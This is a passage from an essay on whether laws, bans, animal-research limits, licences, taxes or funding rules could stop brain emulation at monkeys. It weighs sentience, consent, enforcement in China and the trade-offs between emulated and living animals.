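A team planning to emulate a human brain would have good reason to rehearse on a monkey brain first. If the law forbade that, the team could still go on to a human, at greater risk. A ban on emulating monkeys would stop human emulation only if the monkey stage were necessary, and nobody has shown that it is.

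### Sympathy and the law

According to Birch, each of us has a point at which an animal seems so unlike humans that we start to doubt whether it feels anything. A small minority doubt this of some mammals, especially non-primates. Some of them link consciousness to the granular prefrontal cortex, tissue at the front of the brain that primates have and rodents, on most accounts, lack. Others start to doubt at birds or fish. But Birch has met very few people who can sustain a doubt about cats, dogs or rats.

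If his impression is right, nearly everyone who thinks monkeys can feel thinks mice can too. The main gap in public belief would then be between mammals and fish. This is one philosopher's experience rather than a survey, and it concerns living animals, not emulations.

People might judge emulations differently. Birch expects them to dismiss the possible feelings of a virtual insect, fish or mouse because it could not pass any test based on language. A virtual monkey would fail such a test too, but people might sympathize with it if the laboratory gave it a face, because its expressions would resemble ours. If the laboratory didn't, a virtual mouse with large eyes might attract more sympathy than a virtual macaque whose pain appeared only as a line on a graph.

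Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a better reason to take emulations seriously in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. She argues that we can infer something about other animals' experiences because their brains share an ancestry with ours, whereas language models have no such connection to us. A commenter on her essay accepts that a good brain emulation would probably have experiences like the original's, but warns that a slight error could cause suffering that never showed in its behaviour. The argument from shared ancestry is a much stronger reason to treat emulations differently from chatbots than to treat monkeys differently from mice, since monkeys and mice both share an ancestry with us.

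The law distinguishes between monkeys and mice. Chomanski considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but points out that the Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. The Act covers monkeys, so if Congress applied its present categories to software, an emulated macaque would have some protection and an emulated mouse would have none. European law protects both animals but requires a stronger justification for using a monkey.

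Monkeys have more legal protection than mice, but the laws that protect them also allow brain surgery on living macaques under certain conditions. A legislator who followed the example of these laws would attach conditions to emulations rather than forbid them.

### A macaque and a mouse before one ethics board

A laboratory might emulate a macaque and a mouse so that both emulations predict the original animal's behaviour equally accurately, including behaviour the developers didn't use for tuning. Suppose the laboratory asks its ethics board to approve the same experiment on both. Researchers would heat the virtual hand or paw until the animal pulls it away, then give a virtual painkiller and measure the difference. The board approves the experiment on the mouse but rejects the one on the macaque.

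The monkey and mouse emulations both copy adult vertebrates, so Birch would count both as sentience candidates. He also says that precautions should depend on signs of sentience, not on intelligence or brain size. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, which is to treat each emulation like the original animal, the board might treat the two differently, but only to the extent that it already treats living monkeys and mice differently.

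The board could reply that the macaque has more to lose, because it may need companions more and may remember the last session and dread the next. This would be a good reason to reject an experiment that kept the macaque alone for weeks, but a weaker reason to reject a brief burn, particularly if the macaque lives in a virtual troop between sessions.

One could test the board's reasons by hiding each animal's species from the members. They would see only how long each animal guarded its injury, how much food it gave up to avoid the heat, and whether it later kept away from the place where it was hurt. If they would treat the two alike on this evidence, but differently once they learned which was the monkey, they would be protecting the macaque because of its species rather than its sentience. A democracy may choose to do that.

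The decision could also increase suffering. A commenter on Elmore's essay worries that if a pause stopped only the most advanced AI systems, people might run many more copies of weaker ones to do the same work. The commenter compares this to the "small animal replacement problem", in which someone who switches from beef to chicken causes more animals to die, because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

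A macaque has about 91 times as many neurons as a mouse, so the processors needed for one emulated macaque could run roughly 91 emulated mice. If a laboratory replaced the macaque with that many mice, it would reduce suffering only if the macaque's pain counted for more than 91 times as much as a mouse's. The EU's animal research directive requires researchers to use as few animals as possible and to choose those with the least capacity to suffer. These requirements might conflict here, because replacing the macaque with mice would mean using more animals.

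### Few facilities, then one file

A halt at monkeys would affect very few people today. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Mapping a macaque brain down to its synapses would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Chomanski similarly argues that secret laboratories for any kind of brain emulation would need large resources and many staff, and that investigators might be able to detect them by their energy use.

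The rules would be harder to enforce once a monkey's brain had been mapped. Most of the proposed rules would apply only when someone planned to run an emulation, and by then mapping, the most conspicuous stage, would be over. The map would be a file that is easy to copy, and several companies and governments already have enough processors to run the emulation.

Another commenter on Elmore's essay argues that an effective ban on digital minds would mean controlling every computer in the world, perhaps through a totalitarian world government. Someone replied that governments can ban things now and deal with the situation as it is, instead of assuming that a speculative future is inevitable. The reply is more convincing for macaque emulation at present, because nobody can build an emulated macaque at home without the data. The commenter's worry would become serious if someone published a complete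 brain map along with the recordings needed to set the model's parameters. A lasting halt would therefore require regulators to control access to the data as well as the running of the emulation. Chomanski adds that outlawing emulations could create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

Halting now would also sacrifice little, mainly because nobody is close to emulating a macaque. Birch sees little commercial value in copying animals' nervous systems, but by the time a macaque emulation was possible, some government or company would have thought it worth billions. Zanichelli and colleagues mention several possible benefits, including faster tests of treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. Some researchers also hope emulation will lead to AI systems whose brain-like design makes them easier to align with human values. If an emulated macaque reliably predicted which depression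 drugs would work in people, pharmaceutical companies would fight a ban.

Governments that wanted to halt the research while giving up little would therefore need to act early. Birch's similar "run-ahead principle" is that regulation of sentient AI should reflect the risks of credible future technology as well as those of current systems. Like the British and New Zealand ape bans, an early ban on emulating monkeys would require little sacrifice when it passed. Keeping it would be harder decades later, when the research had become valuable and a new government could repeal the ban.

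### Would China comply?

The argument is weakest on compliance. The essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* observes that Western actors may be better able to restrain Western AI developers than Chinese ones. It is about AI in general, but the problem is greater for monkey emulation because the most ambitious macaque mapping programmes are led from China.

The United States was able to end most of the world's invasive chimpanzee research on its own because its laboratories did most of it. China would now lose the most from a ban on macaque mapping. If Western governments banned macaque emulation and China did not, the ban would stop little except work that Western laboratories might have done later. The main programmes are already in China and could carry on, and scientists elsewhere who wanted to continue could try to move there.

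The Chinese government could easily enforce a ban, since state institutes do most of the mapping. It might want one in order to keep foreign partners. If the European Union tightened its rules, Chinese members of the mapping consortium might feel some pressure to follow because of Poo's promise about the consortium's ethical standards. But the promise concerns experiments on animals, and a laboratory could say it does not cover software.

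### Other places where the work could stop

A rule based on evidence of sentience would apply long before anyone emulated a monkey's brain. The moratorium that Birch discusses would cover emulations of the adult fruit fly, though perhaps not of the larval zebrafish, because he thinks the sentience of young vertebrates needs further research.

Halting fruit fly emulation would damage the field more than halting macaque emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think successful emulations of small animals are needed partly to justify the large investments that mammals would require. Without a working fly emulation, backers might never pay for a mouse or a macaque. But a government would struggle to persuade voters to give up promising neuroscience for the sake of virtual flies when people routinely kill real ones.

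The mouse is a more realistic alternative to primates as the point where rules would stop progress. Most people believe that mice feel pain, and the first emulated mammal would probably be a mouse. On Schons's optimistic dates, it would arrive in the 2030s, at least several years before a macaque could. By the time anyone was ready to emulate a monkey, governments would already have decided whether laboratories could run virtual mammals. If they had licensed thousands of virtual mice, they could still refuse to license virtual monkeys, but laboratories, inspectors and the public would be used to such licences.

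A ban on emulating primates would be easiest to pass for great apes. No one has announced a plan to emulate a chimpanzee, and restrictions on ape research already keep laboratories in many countries from making the live recordings that an emulation would need. Such a ban would require researchers to give up almost nothing and would probably be popular. But it would not stop any known project, and researchers could go from monkeys to humans without emulating an ape.

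Governments might instead allow virtual monkeys as laboratory tools and restrict only human emulations. Apart from concerns about suffering, people have reason to fear human emulations as a threat that emulated macaques would not pose. The commenter who worries about world government also points out that a digital person could copy itself, run faster than a human brain and restore itself from backups, so such people might soon outnumber and outperform everyone else.

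Cost or a lack of recordings may also stop the work before any rule does. Hardware is another obstacle according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who find that computer memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations the size of a mammal's brain more than raw processing power does. If a macaque project fails for any of these reasons, there will be no monkey emulation for a ban to stop. This seems the most likely outcome for the next 15 years or so, unless AI speeds up laboratory work much more than Schons expects.

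After that, where a rule would most plausibly stop emulation depends on what the public cares about. Concern about sentience in general would likely lead to a stop at the fly or the mouse, and fear of digital people to a stop at humans. Monkeys would be the stopping point only if the public were comfortable with virtual mice but not virtual monkeys, and if China agreed.

### A person who can consent

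Suppose a woman with an incurable illness agrees to let scientists preserve and scan her brain when she dies, then run an emulation of it. The law allows this, but forbids another team that is ready to emulate a macaque's brain from running the emulation. Could such a law be justified?

The difference is easy to defend at first, because the woman and her emulation could protect their interests in ways a macaque could not. The woman understands the project, can set conditions and can refuse. If the emulation works, it can tell the operators that it is in pain and ask them to stop. Chomanski thinks humanlike emulations could also earn money and pay competing companies to protect them, or choose citizenship in whichever country treated them best. If the emulation was the same person as the woman, she could sign a contract for its protection before she died.

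But the emulation may not be the same person as the woman. If it is someone new, she has consented on another person's behalf. Chomanski points out that nobody can agree to their own creation, so the makers of an emulation impose its vulnerability on it. Parents do something similar, but children normally become less dependent as they grow up, while an emulation might remain vulnerable to its operators for as long as it ran.

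The woman's consent therefore justifies less than it seems to. It matters more that the emulation could complain or leave, but it could do so only if it worked well enough. A faulty first attempt might feel pain but be unable to speak, leaving it as helpless as the monkey.

The law would also reverse the usual order of medical research. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, says that experiments on people should build on the results of animal experiments. If the law banned the macaque emulation but allowed the human one, researchers would first discover the method's mistakes while emulating a person.

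Hepatitis C researchers plan to replace chimpanzees with human volunteers, whom they can cure afterwards. The makers of a faulty human emulation could pause it, but they might not know how to repair it, and deleting it might amount to killing someone.

A government could still reasonably prefer emulating a consenting person to emulating a monkey, which cannot consent, if the method were reliable enough. But that preference would not stop emulation at nonhuman primates, because researchers could continue with humans. The rule would have to cover both to end the work.

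### Stopping the recordings instead

Limits on experiments with living monkeys could prevent a macaque emulation even if they didn't apply to software. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg told an audience that researchers can't replace animal tests with simulations until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on animals.

Researchers would need to do more than record a living brain's activity to emulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that passive recordings are often not enough to set a model's values, because different values can produce the same activity. Researchers then have to interfere with the brain, for example by using light to switch particular neurons on or off, and watch how other neurons respond. Using light this way in a monkey means inserting light-sensitive proteins into its neurons and delivering light to its brain, usually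 through surgery.

Animal law already applies to this work. Officials can inspect a laboratory and check whether a surgeon has opened a monkey's skull without deciding whether machines can be conscious. If a country ended invasive brain research on monkeys, its scientists could not collect the recordings for a macaque emulation, even if running one remained legal.

European laboratories might still get the recordings from abroad. The EU directive regulates what researchers do to animals, and does not forbid a European laboratory to download data from a Chinese one. Old recordings would be less useful, because an emulation ideally needs the wiring and activity of the same monkey. But a single well-recorded monkey could supply the data for any number of copies, so a ban after that experiment would be too late to prevent them. And if scientists learned to infer what neurons do from their structure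 and molecules, they would need far fewer recordings from living animals.

Limits on monkey experiments would also affect a macaque emulation more than a human one. Some patients have electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy or paralysis, and they can consent to research. Their recordings cover only a tiny part of the brain, as monkey recordings do, but could continue under a ban on monkey experiments. A country that gave up research on living monkeys might therefore push its researchers to try emulating human brains sooner.

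In Europe and the United States, animal law seems more likely than a new rule on sentience to delay macaque emulation, because it already exists and both governments and campaigners want fewer monkey experiments. Without similar limits in China, though, the delay would leave the work to Chinese laboratories.

### Would people give up a way to spare living monkeys?

People who care about laboratory monkeys might support rules for virtual ones, but they also have a reason to oppose a halt, because emulations could replace living animals. IEET describes a perfect copy of an animal as "the ideal lab animal" in its notice of a talk by Sandberg.

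Whether the exchange would reduce suffering depends on how many emulations researchers ran. Suppose an emulated macaque has a probability *p* of being able to feel, and would suffer as much as a living one if it could. Replacing one painful experiment on a living monkey with *n* runs on emulations reduces expected suffering only if *n* × *p* is less than 1. If *p* is 0.1, the laboratory could run up to nine emulations for each living monkey it spared and still reduce expected suffering.

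Laboratories might well exceed that limit, since a virtual animal needs no cage and researchers could repeat an experiment overnight with slightly different doses. A cap on the number of runs would keep most of the benefit, so the chance of sparing living monkeys supports regulating emulations more than banning them.

The benefit would also be limited, because researchers use many laboratory monkeys to test how a drug affects the liver, heart or immune system, and an emulated brain could not replace them. The monkeys most likely to benefit are those used in brain research.

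Support for a halt would probably change once the emulation worked. Researchers would need living monkeys to build it, so campaigners could oppose the project to protect those animals. A ban on the finished emulation would force researchers to return to living monkeys or give up the research, so some campaigners who had opposed the emulation might then defend its use.

### Licences, taxes and funding rules

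Governments could restrain monkey emulation without banning it. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that efforts to prevent digital minds can partly succeed, just as a vaccine can be valuable without stopping every case of a disease. The essay criticises an argument its author often hears, that prevention is hopeless because it would require a ban and a ban is out of reach.

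One of its suggestions is a tax on AI systems that rises with the number of features suggesting they may have moral status, and perhaps with the number of copies in use. An AI company could avoid the tax by choosing a design that did the same job without those features. The makers of a macaque emulation could not, because they would be trying to reproduce everything the monkey's brain does. They could, however, limit the emulation to part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and a tax on each hour of running time would discourage them from making thousands of copies. The tax would have less effect on a state institute, because the government would be paying it to itself.

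Liability could help when the emulation cannot complain. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of mistreated animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would reward them for watching laboratories, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse being found, or even in it happening. He thinks insurers might limit such problems. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* also proposes insurance requirements, with small penalties or none until independent evaluators can judge cases reliably. Developers who expected large penalties later would have a reason to be careful from the start.

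Licences could become stricter as a project advanced. A model of the visual cortex might need only registration, while a whole brain with a working body would need outside review before anyone switched it on. The essay suggests that licence holders might have to preserve their systems, interview them about their welfare and let them leave an interaction. A virtual macaque could not be interviewed, but its operators could save its file and let it leave a task, as a living monkey can leave a touchscreen puzzle in its enclosure.

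According to the essay, AI companies could cheat by hiding signs of moral status instead of removing whatever causes them. A laboratory could, for example, disconnect the muscles of an emulated macaque's virtual face, so that the monkey no longer grimaced but might still be in pain. Inspectors would therefore have to examine activity in the emulated brain as well as the animal's behaviour.

Chomanski doubts that licensing would work well, because interest groups could influence the officials who granted the licences. He also finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect their subjects, and cites complaints that officials under-enforce American animal welfare law. These are serious problems, but officials would have to enforce a ban too.

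Funding rules look more promising for monkeys than any of these measures. Governments pay for most primate brain mapping, and the United States did much to end chimpanzee research by withdrawing federal money. A public funder could support macaque maps and models of single brain areas but refuse to pay for running a whole-brain emulation until an independent panel had approved it. So few people work on emulation that a handful of large funders could slow the field considerably. They could also change the rule quickly if the evidence changed. But the rule would not bind private donors or companies, and the Chinese government would decide whether to adopt it in China, which has the most ambitious macaque programmes.
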